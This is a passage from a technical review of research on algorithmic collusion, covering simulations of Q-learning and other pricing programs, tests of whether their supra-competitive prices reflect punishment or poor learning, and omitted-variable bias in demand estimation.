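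When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, average Δ fell sharply to 18.5%, not far above the 12% that the price grid could produce by itself. Each program had only 15 entries to learn and settled within about 5,000 rounds. The programs can evidently learn to price almost competitively in this market when they cannot respond to each other's past prices. This makes it harder to attribute the high prices in the main experiment to the demand formula or the price grid alone.

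### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested what would happen to a seller that cut its price, which can't be inferred from high profits. They let a pair of programs settle, then made one seller charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most in that round given the rival's current price. The rival kept following its learned rule. From the next round on, both sellers followed their learned rules, and the researchers recorded how prices changed.

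In sessions where both sellers had settled on 1.78, the rival lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.55, in the round after the cut. It did so whether the first seller had dropped to 1.43 or only to 1.74. The first seller also moved to about 1.55, raising its price after a large cut and lowering it further after a small one. Prices then climbed gradually and in most cases returned to their old level after five to seven rounds.

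This sequence makes the price cut unprofitable. As calculated above, the seller gains about 0.03 by dropping its price from 1.78 to 1.62 for one round. In the next round, when both sellers charge about 1.55, it earns roughly 0.25 instead of 0.32. That loss of 0.07 is more than twice the gain, and several more rounds of reduced profit follow. On average, a forced cut from 1.78 lowered the seller's total discounted profit by 3% to 4%.

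Calvano and colleagues report that the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, though a table in their online appendix gives 93.6% for the two-seller experiment. In the replication in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, the cut lost money in 92% of pairs. The average gain in the first round was 0.035, and the average loss afterwards was 0.208. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs, after 4.7 rounds on average. It is therefore well established that a single-round cut is usually unprofitable, but these results don't show whether a longer or cleverer departure would be profitable.

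The rival responded more strongly when prices had started higher. It lowered its price by about 8% from 1.66 and by almost 20% from 1.97. The size of the forced cut had little effect on how far the rival lowered its price or how long the response lasted. A five-round cut produced much the same pattern as a one-round cut.

Calvano and colleagues emphasize the response to small price cuts. When one seller cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers then drop to about 1.55, far below the initial cut. They argue that a system drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to move further away first, whereas a punishment would look like this. They also found that settings with harsher responses tended to have a higher Δ, with a correlation of 0.76. Some of that correlation may be mechanical, since sellers that start from higher prices have further to fall. In the replication, rivals usually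 lowered their prices after a forced price increase as well, which complicates the punishment interpretation.

### Why permanent punishment never appears

The textbook threat is to respond to any price cut by returning to the competitive price permanently. Calvano and colleagues never saw programs learn this strategy. The table can represent it, because a program can treat its own low price in the last round as a sign that punishment is under way. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* wrote such a rule by hand into a table of the same size, and it worked as intended.

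Exploration keeps the sellers from learning the permanent rule. Suppose both followed it but each still picked a random price once in 100 rounds. One of them would accidentally break the arrangement within about 50 rounds on average. To restore it, both would have to pick the high price at random in the same round. Each does so with probability 0.01/15, so this would happen about once in 2 million rounds. The sellers would spend almost all of their training at the competitive price, and the rule would never earn enough for them to prefer it. A rule that leads back to high prices within a few rounds can survive these accidents.

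The learned rules reliably lead back to high prices. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their long-run prices from all 225 situations, including those in which both sellers had changed their prices. Half of the returns took five rounds or fewer, and few took more than ten. Calvano and colleagues compare this pattern with the "stick-and-carrot" strategies that the economist Dilip Abreu described in 1986, in which a short, severe price war precedes a return to cooperation. The programs' price wars are milder, since prices stay above the competitive level, and the return is gradual rather than sudden.

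Different pairs of programs reach this result through very different tables. Even among sessions that ended at the same price, the only recognisable pattern in the averaged rules was a high price at the long-run point and lower prices elsewhere. Coordination was also specific to each pair. When Calvano and colleagues matched programs from different sessions, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs then kept learning without exploring and became stable again in less than a tenth of the original time, with Δ somewhat below its original level.

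### Sellers who take turns

In the experiment above, both sellers change their prices at the same time. Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considered this unlikely in practice and had them take turns instead. Each price stays in force for two rounds, and the seller whose turn it is can see its rival's current price. The program needs no other information, because that price determines who will make the next sale. A seller can therefore punish its rival without any record of earlier rounds.

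Klein's market is simpler in other ways. The goods are identical, cost is zero, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market, selling 1 − p units at price p. Sellers with equal prices split the market. In the main version, prices rise in six equal steps from 0 to 1, so there are seven prices, seven situations and only 49 table entries. When both sellers charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per round.

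The update has to cover two rounds, since the rival moves before the program can act again:

**Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δπ′ + δ²·max Q(s′, a′)]**.

Here π is the program's profit in the round when it sets its price, and π′ is its profit in the next round, after the rival has responded. Klein set α to 0.3 and δ to 0.95, started every entry at zero, and ran 1,000 sessions of 500,000 rounds. The probability of exploring fell from 100% at the start to 0.1% halfway through and 0.0001% at the end.

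Taking turns also changes the competitive benchmark, because a patient seller can do better by raising its price and letting the rival follow than by pricing at or just above cost. Klein used the most competitive outcome that the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole identified in a theoretical model. In that outcome, sellers undercut each other step by step and then start again from a high price. Each seller earns an average profit of about 0.061 per round, roughly half the monopoly profit.

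In 667 of the 1,000 sessions, the sellers earned more than this benchmark and neither could have gained by changing its rule. Of these sessions, 241 ended at the monopoly price. Klein then forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 sessions. The cut set off a downward price spiral that cost the seller more than it had gained, and prices returned to 0.5 within a few rounds. The average price path shows a gradual recovery, as in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, but for a different reason. In each of Klein's sessions, the price jumped back in a single step, and the average looks smooth only because the jumps came at different times.

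With 24 price steps instead of six, the sellers rarely settled on a fixed price. Most sessions ended in Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other by small amounts until the price is low, then one of them jumps to a high price and the undercutting begins again. The same seller made the jump every time. Its rival could then undercut the new high price, and typically earned about as much as a seller in a perfect cartel, or more, while the seller that made the jumps earned less. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, although almost none of these sessions ended in an equilibrium.

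Klein doesn't isolate why the finer grid has this effect, but there are two plausible reasons. First, smaller steps make undercutting more profitable. From the monopoly price of 0.5, a seller that cuts its price by one of the six large steps raises its profit for the round from 0.125 to 0.222, while one that cuts it by one of the 24 small steps raises it to 0.248. Second, the sellers have more to learn, because the table grows from 49 entries to 625.

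Even the coarse grid produces a mixture of outcomes. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, reran Klein's main version and sorted the sessions by their final prices. A minority ended at the monopoly price. Others ended at different fixed prices above the competitive level or in incomplete Edgeworth cycles. An average price of, say, 0.42 could therefore come from a mixture of sessions in which few sellers ever charged close to 0.42.

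### Which settings change the result

In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, changing the learning rate (α) and how quickly exploration declines (β) moved Δ by at most 20 percentage points. Δ tended to be highest when both were low, so that the programs explored for a long time and updated their estimates slowly, but lowering either too far reduced Δ again. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports results for a range of values of the same two settings in a market where sellers can see changes in demand, with profits between 65% and 90% of the best collusive outcome.

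In Klein's results, profits and the share of equilibria generally fell as the learning rate approached 0, where the program barely learns, or 1, where it keeps only its latest experience.

Starting values also matter, though Δ stayed above 70% for all those that Calvano and colleagues tried. It was lowest when the entries were based on a rival that always charged the competitive price or threatened permanent punishment. It was highest, close to full collusion, when every entry started at the same very high value and the researchers switched random exploration off. Trying a price then lowers its entry, so the program moves on to the others and explores without random choices. Starting from zero left the pricing patterns unchanged in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*. However, *Learning to Charge More* proves that programs starting from zero can become locked into a price,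 which can be competitive or collusive. The simulations' robustness to starting values is therefore an experimental finding that may not hold in every design.

The discount factor is harder to interpret because it affects learning as well as patience. The low Δ of 16% at δ = 0.35 fits the theory of collusion, but Δ rises slightly as δ falls further, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to the update formula. When profits are steady, the weight of new information relative to old is α(1 − δ), which is 0.0075 at δ = 0.95 and 0.0975 at δ = 0.35, so less patient programs also react more strongly to recent profits. Calvano and colleagues and Klein found that profits fall when δ is very close to 1, because new profits then have almost no weight. Raising δ to represent sellers who reprice every few minutes can therefore make the programs look less collusive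 just because they learn badly.

The range of available prices has an effect separate from that of their number. When Calvano and colleagues extended the grid downwards to just below cost, Δ fell but stayed above 60%. The programs almost never settle on such low prices, but they try them early in training, which changes what they learn about the other prices. Memory has mixed effects in Klein's market. Letting both programs also remember their own last price raised profits moderately but slowed learning. When Siegieda gave the two sellers different amounts of memory, cycles became rarer or disappeared and more sessions ended at fixed prices.

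In all of these experiments, the researcher chooses the settings for both sellers. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, asked what would happen if each seller chose its own. They simulated two Q-learning programs selling identical goods for 40,000 rounds, with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor for each seller. Only one pair of choices gave neither seller a reason to change its settings. In that pair, both sellers used a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an exploration rate of about 28%, and prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level.

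Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strongly collusive prices require the designers to coordinate their settings. That conclusion depends on how they measure success. They count profits from the first round, so exploration lowers the total and patience has little time to raise it, whereas Calvano and colleagues count only profits after learning has finished. The designers could also choose only a constant exploration rate, so none could try the fading exploration used in the standard experiment. Still, the simulation shows that we can't assume competing firms would choose the usual settings.

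## Testing whether high prices are collusion or poor learning

Two trained programs may both charge 1.78 because each would lose profit by cutting its price, or because neither has learned that a cut would raise its profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious. The profit gain Δ cannot distinguish the two cases. As *Artificial Collusion* points out, two sellers that always charged the monopoly price, regardless of what the other did, would have a Δ of 1, although either could undercut the other forever without a response. Researchers therefore examine the learned rules, or change the conditions of learning and see whether prices stay high.

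### Whether each seller is making a best response

One check is to freeze one seller's learned rule and calculate the most the other could earn against it. The standard experiment is small enough for an exact calculation, because a frozen rule gives a fixed response in each of the 225 situations. If neither seller could gain by changing its rule, the pair is in equilibrium.

At the settings used for their detailed results, Calvano and colleagues found that 50.5% of sessions ended in equilibrium, judged only on the situations the sellers reached. The share was about two-thirds where prices were constant, 29% where they repeated every two rounds, and under 3% in longer cycles. Sellers that missed the best response usually missed it narrowly. Forgone profit averaged 0.2%, or less than 0.001 a round on a profit of about 0.32. Often the ideal price fell between two listed prices and the seller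 picked the wrong one of the two. Equilibria were rarer with less exploration, but average forgone profit did not exceed 1.2% at any setting.

An equilibrium at a high price is strong evidence of collusion. The sessions in equilibrium had an average Δ of 85%, and at such prices a seller can normally raise its profit in the current round by cutting its price. If keeping the price high is still a best response, a cut must reduce the seller's later profit by at least as much as it gains, and only the rival's reaction can cause that loss. Harrington's definition of collusion requires this link between one firm's price and its rivals' later prices.

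The check is less informative about whether the rival's reaction is in its own interest. When Calvano and colleagues included the situations that sellers reach only after a disturbance, pairs were very rarely in equilibrium, and forgone profit averaged 1.8%. A program may therefore give up more profit than necessary when it responds to a price cut. The response can still deter undercutting, because a program that has stopped learning will carry it out regardless.

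*Artificial Collusion*, by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel, applies the same check to a market small enough to list every rule. The paper appeared in 2026, and the figures here come from its 2022 working version. Demand and costs are standard, but each seller can charge only 1.47 or 1.92. That leaves the sixteen rules described in the first section. At δ = 0.95, only three of them form an equilibrium when both sellers use them and exploration has faded. In 1,000 sessions, the sellers ended as follows:

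| Rules at the end of the session | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Both punish a cut for one round, then return to the high price | 41% |
| Both punish a cut permanently | 2.4% |
| Both always price low | 3.6% |
| Not in equilibrium | 53% |

Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing came from pairs in which at least one seller could have earned more. Letting exploration fade more slowly raised the combined share of the two collusive equilibria to about 55%, and letting it fade much faster reduced it to 1%. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning does not "systematically" learn to collude. In their experiment, 47% of sessions were in equilibrium, close to the 50.5% in the original. The two groups differ mainly in how they treat the remaining sessions. Calvano and colleagues emphasise how little profit the sellers forgo, while den Boer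 and colleagues count every such pair as a failure to learn.

The timing of learning in the two-price market is evidence for genuine collusion. While programs explore heavily, punishing rules are not best responses, because random prices keep setting off the punishments. The one-round punishment becomes an equilibrium only when exploration falls below 29%, in round 12,308. Hardly any pairs of programs used it before then, and the number that did began to rise soon afterwards. A failure to notice profitable price cuts would not explain that timing. Den Boer and colleagues instead take the timing to show that this kind of learning is bound to be slow.

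### Removing memory and patience

Collusion requires sellers that can respond to past prices and that put weight on later profits. If prices stay high when either condition is missing, a threat of punishment is probably not the cause. In the standard experiment, prices did not stay high when either condition was removed or weakened. The price grid alone could account for a Δ of 12%, and Δ was only slightly higher than that when sellers had no memory and about 16% when the discount factor δ was 0.35. Δ rose slightly as δ fell further, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to faster updating.

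Both versions of the check change more than the programs' ability to collude. Removing memory shrinks each program's table, so the programs may price well because they have less to learn. Lowering δ leaves the table at full size but also makes learning easier, because later profits get less weight in every estimate. Still, the programs priced almost competitively in both cases, so they are unlikely to have been just too crude to find a profitable price cut.

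Some other simulations fail this check. In Waltman and Kaymak's market, sellers chose quantities, so lower output meant higher prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that output fell even further below the competitive level when the programs had no memory and no concern for the future, a result that punishment cannot explain.

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022; final version 2024) shows how high prices can arise between programs that have no memory and consider only current profit. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 to supply, and buyers will pay up to 10. The programs choose from 100 prices, of which the highest competitive one is 2.13. All 1,000 sessions ended above that price, with a median of 8.39 and a minimum of 4.65.

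The cause is *asynchronous* updating, standard in Q-learning, in which a program corrects only the entry for the price it has just charged. In one session, both sellers settled on 8.89 and earned about 3.4 each. A slightly lower price would have won the whole market and earned almost twice as much. But the entries for lower prices had fallen earlier in training, when the rival often charged even less. Since 8.89 now earned more than the table's estimate for any other price, neither program tried the lower prices again, and their entries stayed outdated.

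With *synchronous* updating, a program also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's current price, and corrects all those entries at once. No session then ended above 2.13, and prices settled within about 115 rounds, compared with more than 4,500 under asynchronous updating. However, the program needs the rival's price and the demand formula to do this. Asker and colleagues also tried a less demanding version, which assumes only that lowering a price never reduces sales. If a program sells one unit at 7, it would have sold at least one at 6, so it raises the entry for 6 if that entry is too low. This reduced prices far more than random exploration did. They report broadly similar results for differentiated goods with logit demand, though some asynchronous sessions in that setting ended above the monopoly price or below the competitive one.

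When Asker and colleagues gave the programs memory and made them put weight on future profits, even synchronous updating led to prices above the competitive level, although well below those under asynchronous updating. Part of the increase came from the threat that a price cut would be punished with lower profits later. But a comparison with models in which prices could not depend on the past suggests that a significant part had nothing to do with punishment. Collusion and poor learning can therefore raise prices in a market at the same time.

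### Starting values and exploration

In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues accept that the high prices found by Asker and colleagues are spurious, but attribute them to how the programs explored. Every entry started between 10 and 20, more than any price could earn, and these high starting values, rather than random choices, led the programs to try different prices. This exploration stops once the entries are in line with profits, even if the rival has changed its behaviour since the program last tried a price.

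The reply compares this method with random exploration in a similar market, with a cost of 1, buyers who pay up to 2, and 15 listed prices. Without memory, random exploration almost always led to a price of about 1.07, the lowest listed price above cost, while high starting values led to much higher prices. The same contrast appeared when sellers had memory but δ was close to 0. When δ was high, sellers that explored at random earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit, and a forced price cut set off punishment. The high prices of sellers with no memory or a δ close to 0 were not backed by punishment.

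Waltman and Kaymak's programs did explore at random, but Calvano and colleagues think their exploration faded too fast for proper learning.

It remains unclear how much exploration is enough. Asker and colleagues had also combined high starting values with random exploration, which they stopped after 10,000 rounds. Raising the exploration rate from the lowest they tested to the highest reduced the median price from 8.03 to 4.15, still about twice the competitive price. At the highest rate, the programs were picking random prices in 40% of rounds when exploration ended. The formulas imply about 44 random trials per price in that test, compared with roughly 170 for the programs without memory in the reply, which may explain part of the difference. Asker and colleagues doubt that firms would want to explore so much, since each random price can reduce their profit.

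The reply's evidence on sellers with memory is also incomplete, because it includes only one exploration setting. That setting would provide less than one random trial per entry in a table of 3,375 entries, and even four are barely sufficient by the 2020 paper's standard. Unless the runs with memory used a different setting, the 2020 experiment, with about 20 trials per entry, is better evidence that well-trained programs collude.

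Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin had raised the issue of exploration earlier, in *Artificial intelligence: Can seemingly collusive outcomes be avoided?* (2023), which used a market modelled on electricity. According to *Artificial Collusion*, they suggest that insufficient exploration is one cause of what they call "seemingly collusive" outcomes, and they criticise relying on one-round price cuts as a test. Their later work with a third author found that more sophisticated programs moved towards competitive prices.

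Banchio and Mantegazza's work, mentioned in the first section, offers a mechanism. As Calvano and colleagues describe it, two programs without memory play a prisoner's dilemma and can end up alternating between cooperating and undercutting. Each program updates one entry at a time, and the entry for undercutting changes faster than the entry for cooperating. This can keep the two entries close to the point where the program switches actions. With more exploration or neutral starting values, the programs learn to undercut.

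*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, by Ivan Conjeaud, complicates the no-memory check. In the August 2026 version, two owners each choose a constant exploration rate for a Q-learning program without memory, and care only about its long-run average profit. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium between the owners, both earn strictly more than they would under competition. The programs store no past prices, but their estimates depend on past profits. If a rival keeps undercutting, a program's estimate for the high price falls and it settles on a low one. A program can therefore react to its rival's behaviour through continued learning, even though it has no rule that refers to past prices.

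Each owner in this model has a reason to make its program explore more than its rival's. The program that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and can undercut while the other still charges a high price. In simulations, owners tended to choose more exploration than was good for their joint profit, which reduced but did not eliminate the gains from high prices.

### Bringing in a different rival

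The best-response calculation already shows the most any rival could gain against a program that has finished learning. Calvano and colleagues conclude from the small amounts of forgone profit that there is very little scope for exploiting such a program. They leave open whether a rival could exploit it during training.

*Artificial Collusion* tests this with Exp3, a learning rule with a proven limit on how far its profit can fall short of the best fixed price. The test uses the standard market with 15 prices and counts discounted profit from the first round, rescaled so that competition is 0 and monopoly is 1. With δ = 0.9999, the results for a seller were:

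| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller uses Q-learning** | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| **Seller uses Exp3** | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Exp3 earns more than Q-learning whichever of the two the rival uses, so a firm choosing between them has no reason to pick Q-learning. At δ = 0.95 the choice has almost no effect on discounted profit, because the first 165 rounds account for at least 99.9% of it and neither program learns much in that time.

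These results are compatible with the small amounts of forgone profit in the 2020 experiment. At δ = 0.9999, nearly all discounted profit comes from the first 84,516 rounds. At the end of that period, the Q-learning program still picks random prices 71% of the time. Exp3 mostly exploits this random pricing and has no established collusive arrangement to break up. The test is good evidence against putting an untrained Q-learning program on the market, but it doesn't show how trained programs would fare.

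The score of 0.49 for two Q-learning programs is not evidence of collusion either. Most of the listed prices are above the competitive price, so two sellers who chose among them at random would earn 0.28 each, compared with 0.22 under competition. When den Boer and colleagues centred the list on the competitive price, sellers who priced at random earned 22% less than they would under competition.

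### Whether the price war is a punishment

In the standard experiment, a short price war usually followed the forced price cut and made it unprofitable. *Artificial Collusion* shows with a two-price example that this pattern can also appear outside equilibrium. Suppose each of two sellers prices low only after a round in which the first priced low and the second priced high. Both start at the high price. If the first seller is made to cut its price, both price low in the next round and then return to the high price. The first seller loses by the cut if δ is above about 0.27.

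If the experimenter makes the second seller cut its price instead, the first seller keeps pricing high, so the second could undercut it forever and earn 0.368 a round instead of 0.338. A proper test therefore has to force a cut on each seller in turn to reveal this weakness. The example probably doesn't explain the 2020 results. The two programs were identical before training, so if most pairs were lopsided in this way, close to half of the forced cuts would have been profitable, but fewer than one in ten were.

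Den Boer and colleagues also object that average price paths can hide very different individual paths. They would like researchers to define a reward–punishment scheme formally, count the sessions that contain one, and test permanent price changes as well as one-round cuts.

Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin looked at price increases in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (2024). A seller that raises its price alone gives its rival extra buyers, so there is no cheating to punish. According to the consultancy magazine ThinkSet, they observed price wars after increases as well as cuts, which makes it unclear whether the programs were colluding or just failing to compete. Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion, since the textbook strategy of permanent punishment also responds to any departure from the agreed price, up or down. They admit they find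 it puzzling that programs learn this by trial and error.

The 2020 figures suggest a possible explanation. The rival's average price in response to a cut, converted from the reported percentage changes, was between about 1.51 and 1.60, whether the sellers had settled on 1.62 or 1.97. The learned rules apparently prescribe similar low prices in most situations other than the usual one, so a price increase could lead to them just as a cut does. These prices are also close to 1.58, which *Artificial Collusion* calculates as the best price against a rival that chooses at random. Programs visit unusual situations mainly early in training, when the rival is choosing mostly at random, so some of the apparent punishment may be left over from that period.

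Such a leftover response would still make a price cut unprofitable while the rival's rule stays fixed. But it might not last if the programs kept exploring and learned better responses, so its origin matters for predicting how long high prices would survive.

Other evidence suggests that the programs respond to the incentive to undercut. A price cut wins more sales when demand is temporarily high, so in theory impatient colluding sellers must lower their prices at those times to keep the arrangement stable. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Q-learning programs with a low δ lowered their prices in booms and raised them in downturns, but only when they had a memory of past prices. Leftover estimates from early training would not obviously produce this pattern.

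High prices can also occur without punishment in a market where collusion would be possible. Han (2021), in *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, used the standard logit market with neural-network programs that store past rounds and learn from them repeatedly. When the programs drew on past rounds at random, prices ended close to the competitive level. When they kept only the rounds in which they had earned no more than their rival, prices rose above that level, but the programs learned no reward–punishment scheme. A high price is therefore not necessarily collusive, even when the programs have memory and are patient.

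### Disagreements about facts and about the word "collusion"

Nobody disputes that the sellers studied by Asker and colleagues reached a median price of 8.39 without any threat of punishment. Whether that is collusion depends on the definition. It is collusion under the definition that Bichler and colleagues use, and Conjeaud likewise calls an outcome collusive when both sellers earn more than under competition. But it is not collusion under Harrington's definition, which Calvano and colleagues adopt. The argument over price wars after price increases is also partly about definitions, since both sides accept that these price wars happen.

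Researchers also dispute what counts as "autonomous" collusion. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* objects in its abstract that both firms have to use the same algorithm with the same settings and price list, and start at the same moment, which it suggests would require an explicit cartel agreement. Calvano and colleagues consider collusion autonomous if nobody instructs the programs to collude and the programs do not communicate. Harrington, Abada, Lambin and Meylahn, who come from several sides of the debate, wrote the survey *Algorithmic collusion: Where are we and where should we be going?* (2024), which *Artificial Collusion* cites.

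The factual disagreements are about how much of a price increase would disappear with better learning, whether firms would pay for the exploration this takes, and whether trained programs would keep prices high against different software. More experiments could answer these questions even without an agreed definition of collusion.

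## Sellers that ignore their rivals' prices

An oblivious seller estimates demand from its own prices and sales alone, so it cannot detect and punish a rival's price cut. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) report in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that many firms use simple pricing software of this kind. The software fits a demand curve to past data, charges the price that looks most profitable, adds the new result to the data and repeats. Two such sellers can still end up charging the monopoly price, because each underestimates how strongly buyers respond to its own price.

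### How the fitted line goes wrong

Suppose that costs are zero and that each of two sellers sells

**q = a − b·p + c·r**,

where p is its own price and r is its rival's. This is the linear demand formula from earlier with new letters, so c no longer stands for cost. The seller leaves r out. It fits a straight line to its past prices and sales, and charges the price that would earn the most if that line were correct.

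A seller that raises its price by 1 loses b sales if its rival's price stays the same. But if the two prices have tended to move together, the rival's price was usually higher when the seller's was, which offset some of the loss. If the two prices have varied equally widely and have correlation ρ, the rival's price was higher by ρ on average when the seller's was higher by 1. The fitted slope is therefore −(b − cρ) instead of −b, where c is the number of sales the seller gains when its rival's price rises by 1. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

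If both sellers' past prices average m, the fitted line passes through the average sales, a − bm + cm, at that price. Its intercept is therefore a + c(1 − ρ)m, and the price that looks best is

[a + c(1 − ρ)m] / [2(b − cρ)].

Prices come to rest when this equals m, which gives

**p = a/(2b − c − cρ)**.

With a = 10, b = 2 and c = 1, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Fitted slope | Resting price | Profit per round | Best profit against a rival at that price |
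|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 4 | 24 | 24.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 25 | 28.1 |

The price is competitive when the correlation is 0 and reaches the monopoly level when it is 1. At a correlation of 1, a seller that knew the true demand could cut its price from 5 to 3.75 and earn an eighth more. No threat deters the sellers from cutting. They keep their prices at 5 because they estimate from their data that a cut would win half as many buyers as it really would.

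A negative correlation lowers the price. At ρ = −1, the price would be 2.50, below the competitive level. Ignoring rivals doesn't raise prices by itself, so the explanation has to include a reason for prices to move together.

Baek and colleagues also show that the resting price is the one that would result if each seller gave its rival's profit ρ times as much weight as its own. An investigator who knew the true demand and saw a price of 4 might conclude that the sellers were colluding to some degree, even though each was maximising only its own estimated profit.

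### Starting histories that freeze a high price

The economist Alan Kirman studied sellers with mistaken demand models as early as 1975. Baek and colleagues explain how Cooper and colleagues showed that such sellers' prices can settle at many levels. Cooper and colleagues picked a target price and constructed a short history, without random demand, that would keep both sellers at that price.

The example above makes it possible to build such a history for a price of 4:

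| Round | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's sales | Seller 2's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 onwards | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The two sellers' prices in the first three rounds have a correlation of 0.5. Each seller fits the line q = 12 − 1.5p, which makes 4 look like the best price and predicts sales of 6 units. Both charge 4 and sell 6, so neither has a reason to revise its line. Seller 1 could discover the error by charging 3.50 while its rival stayed at 4, because it would sell 7 units instead of the predicted 6.75.

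Such a test would also complicate the evidence from forced price cuts. If seller 1 charged 3.50 in round 4, seller 2 would sell 5.5 units instead of 6. Seller 2's fitted line would shift down, and it would lower its price to 3.96 in the next round. On a chart this might look like a mild punishment, although seller 2 has no information about the price cut. With thousands of rounds of data, one round of lower sales would barely move the line.

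Cooper and colleagues showed which prices can last, but constructing a history that leads to a given price doesn't show that sellers are likely to reach it. Later research has looked for reasons why prices would become correlated without anyone arranging it.

### Experiments that fall into step

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied sellers that fit no demand line at all. Each program uses a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives every price a score equal to

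**average past profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)**,

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the program has tried that price. The second term is a bonus for prices it has seldom tried. In every round, the program charges the price with the highest score. A monopolist using this rule would be certain to find its best price eventually.

Their main simulations used a refined version of this rule in a market with a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. The sellers chose from 91 prices over two million rounds. Long-run prices were statistically indistinguishable from the competitive price when random swings in profit were large, and from the monopoly price when the swings were small. High prices don't require perfectly predictable demand, since even in the market with the least noise, profit could swing by up to 0.1 in either direction, compared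 with an average of 0.14 at the competitive price and 0.19 at the monopoly price.

For a market with two prices and no noise, Hansen and colleagues prove that the sellers end up charging the high price almost all the time. The profits in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section show why. Each program starts by trying both prices once. Suppose one seller prices high and the other low in the first round, and they swap in the second. Each has now earned 0.5 from the high price and 3 from the low one. Since their records are identical and the rule has no randomness, they make the same choice in every later round, and neither charges a low price against a high one again. Each earns 1 when both price low and 2 when both price high, so the average profit from the low price gradually falls towards 1 while the average from the high price rises towards 2.

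Noise can prevent this because it makes the programs' records differ, so they try different prices at different times. Deliberate randomness has the same effect. When both sellers picked a random price in 1% of rounds and otherwise charged the price with the best average profit, long-run prices were competitive at every noise level. When one seller instead copied the other's price in real time, prices reached the monopoly level at every noise level. Hansen and colleagues say the sellers overestimate price sensitivity, which seems to contradict the derivation above. They appear to mean that the estimated slope, a negative number, is biased upwards, so buyers seem less responsive than they are.

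They also re-examined prices for 830 best-selling products on Amazon, recorded every 25 minutes in 2014 and 2015. The correlation between the top two sellers' prices was usually close to 0 or 1. Products with a steady flow of new reviews, which they take as a sign of steady demand, tended to have more correlated prices and higher prices relative to other sellers, but only the difference in relative prices was statistically significant. This fits the simulations, but they could not observe the sellers' algorithms, demand or costs. Sellers that matched each other's prices or bought from the same wholesaler could also produce correlations close to 1.

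### Estimates that become coupled

Random exploration does not always prevent two programs' profit estimates from becoming linked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) call this statistical link between Q-learning programs "spontaneous coupling". It causes the alternating cooperation and undercutting described in the previous section. If both programs are slow to learn the value of undercutting, cooperation earns good profits and their estimates reinforce the mistake. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Banchio and Mantegazza's proof applies to two programs with the same moderate exploration rate.

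Q-learning programs probably behave differently from the random explorers in the simulations by Hansen and colleagues because they weight old profits differently. The random explorers averaged all past profits equally, so a short spell of joint high pricing changed the average very little. Q-learning with a constant learning rate gives more weight to recent profits, so the same spell can quickly raise both programs' estimates. Baek and colleagues note that the coupling can disappear under other learning rates. Banchio and Mantegazza suggest that programs trained on stored data, rather than while competing, may be less prone to the problem.

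### Correlation after independent experiments

In the model of Baek and colleagues, each seller begins by independently charging random prices around some average. It then fits its demand line and uses that line to set prices from then on. The correlation develops during this second stage.

Suppose both sellers in the running example experiment around a price of 2. Their prices are uncorrelated, so each estimates the slope correctly and first chooses the best reply to a rival at 2, which is (10 + 2)/4 = 3. Both prices rise together from about 2 to 3, so in each seller's records, its own high prices now coincide with its rival's. This makes the fitted slope too flat, so the next price is above the best reply, and both prices stay above their past averages. If the sellers instead experiment around 4.50, their prices also become positively correlated, because both then fall together to about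 3.63.

Baek and colleagues prove that this joint movement sustains itself. Once both prices are above their past averages, neither can be the first to drop below its average, and the same holds in the other direction. With many rounds of data, prices end up above the competitive level if both sellers initially experiment above their best replies to each other's average price, or if both experiment below them. Averages of 4 and 5 meet this condition, but 3 and 5 do not. In that case the first seller's best reply is 3.75, which is above its average, while the second's is 3.25, which is below its average.

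How far prices rise depends on the sellers' initial experiments. Suppose the sellers experiment around the same average price, vary their prices very little, and then follow their estimates indefinitely. Their prices stay at that average if it lies between the competitive and monopoly prices, and otherwise move to the monopoly price. In the example, sellers who experiment around 4 stay at 4, while sellers who experiment around 2 end up at 5. More random variation during the experiments brings the final price closer to the competitive level, because it dilutes the correlation that develops later.

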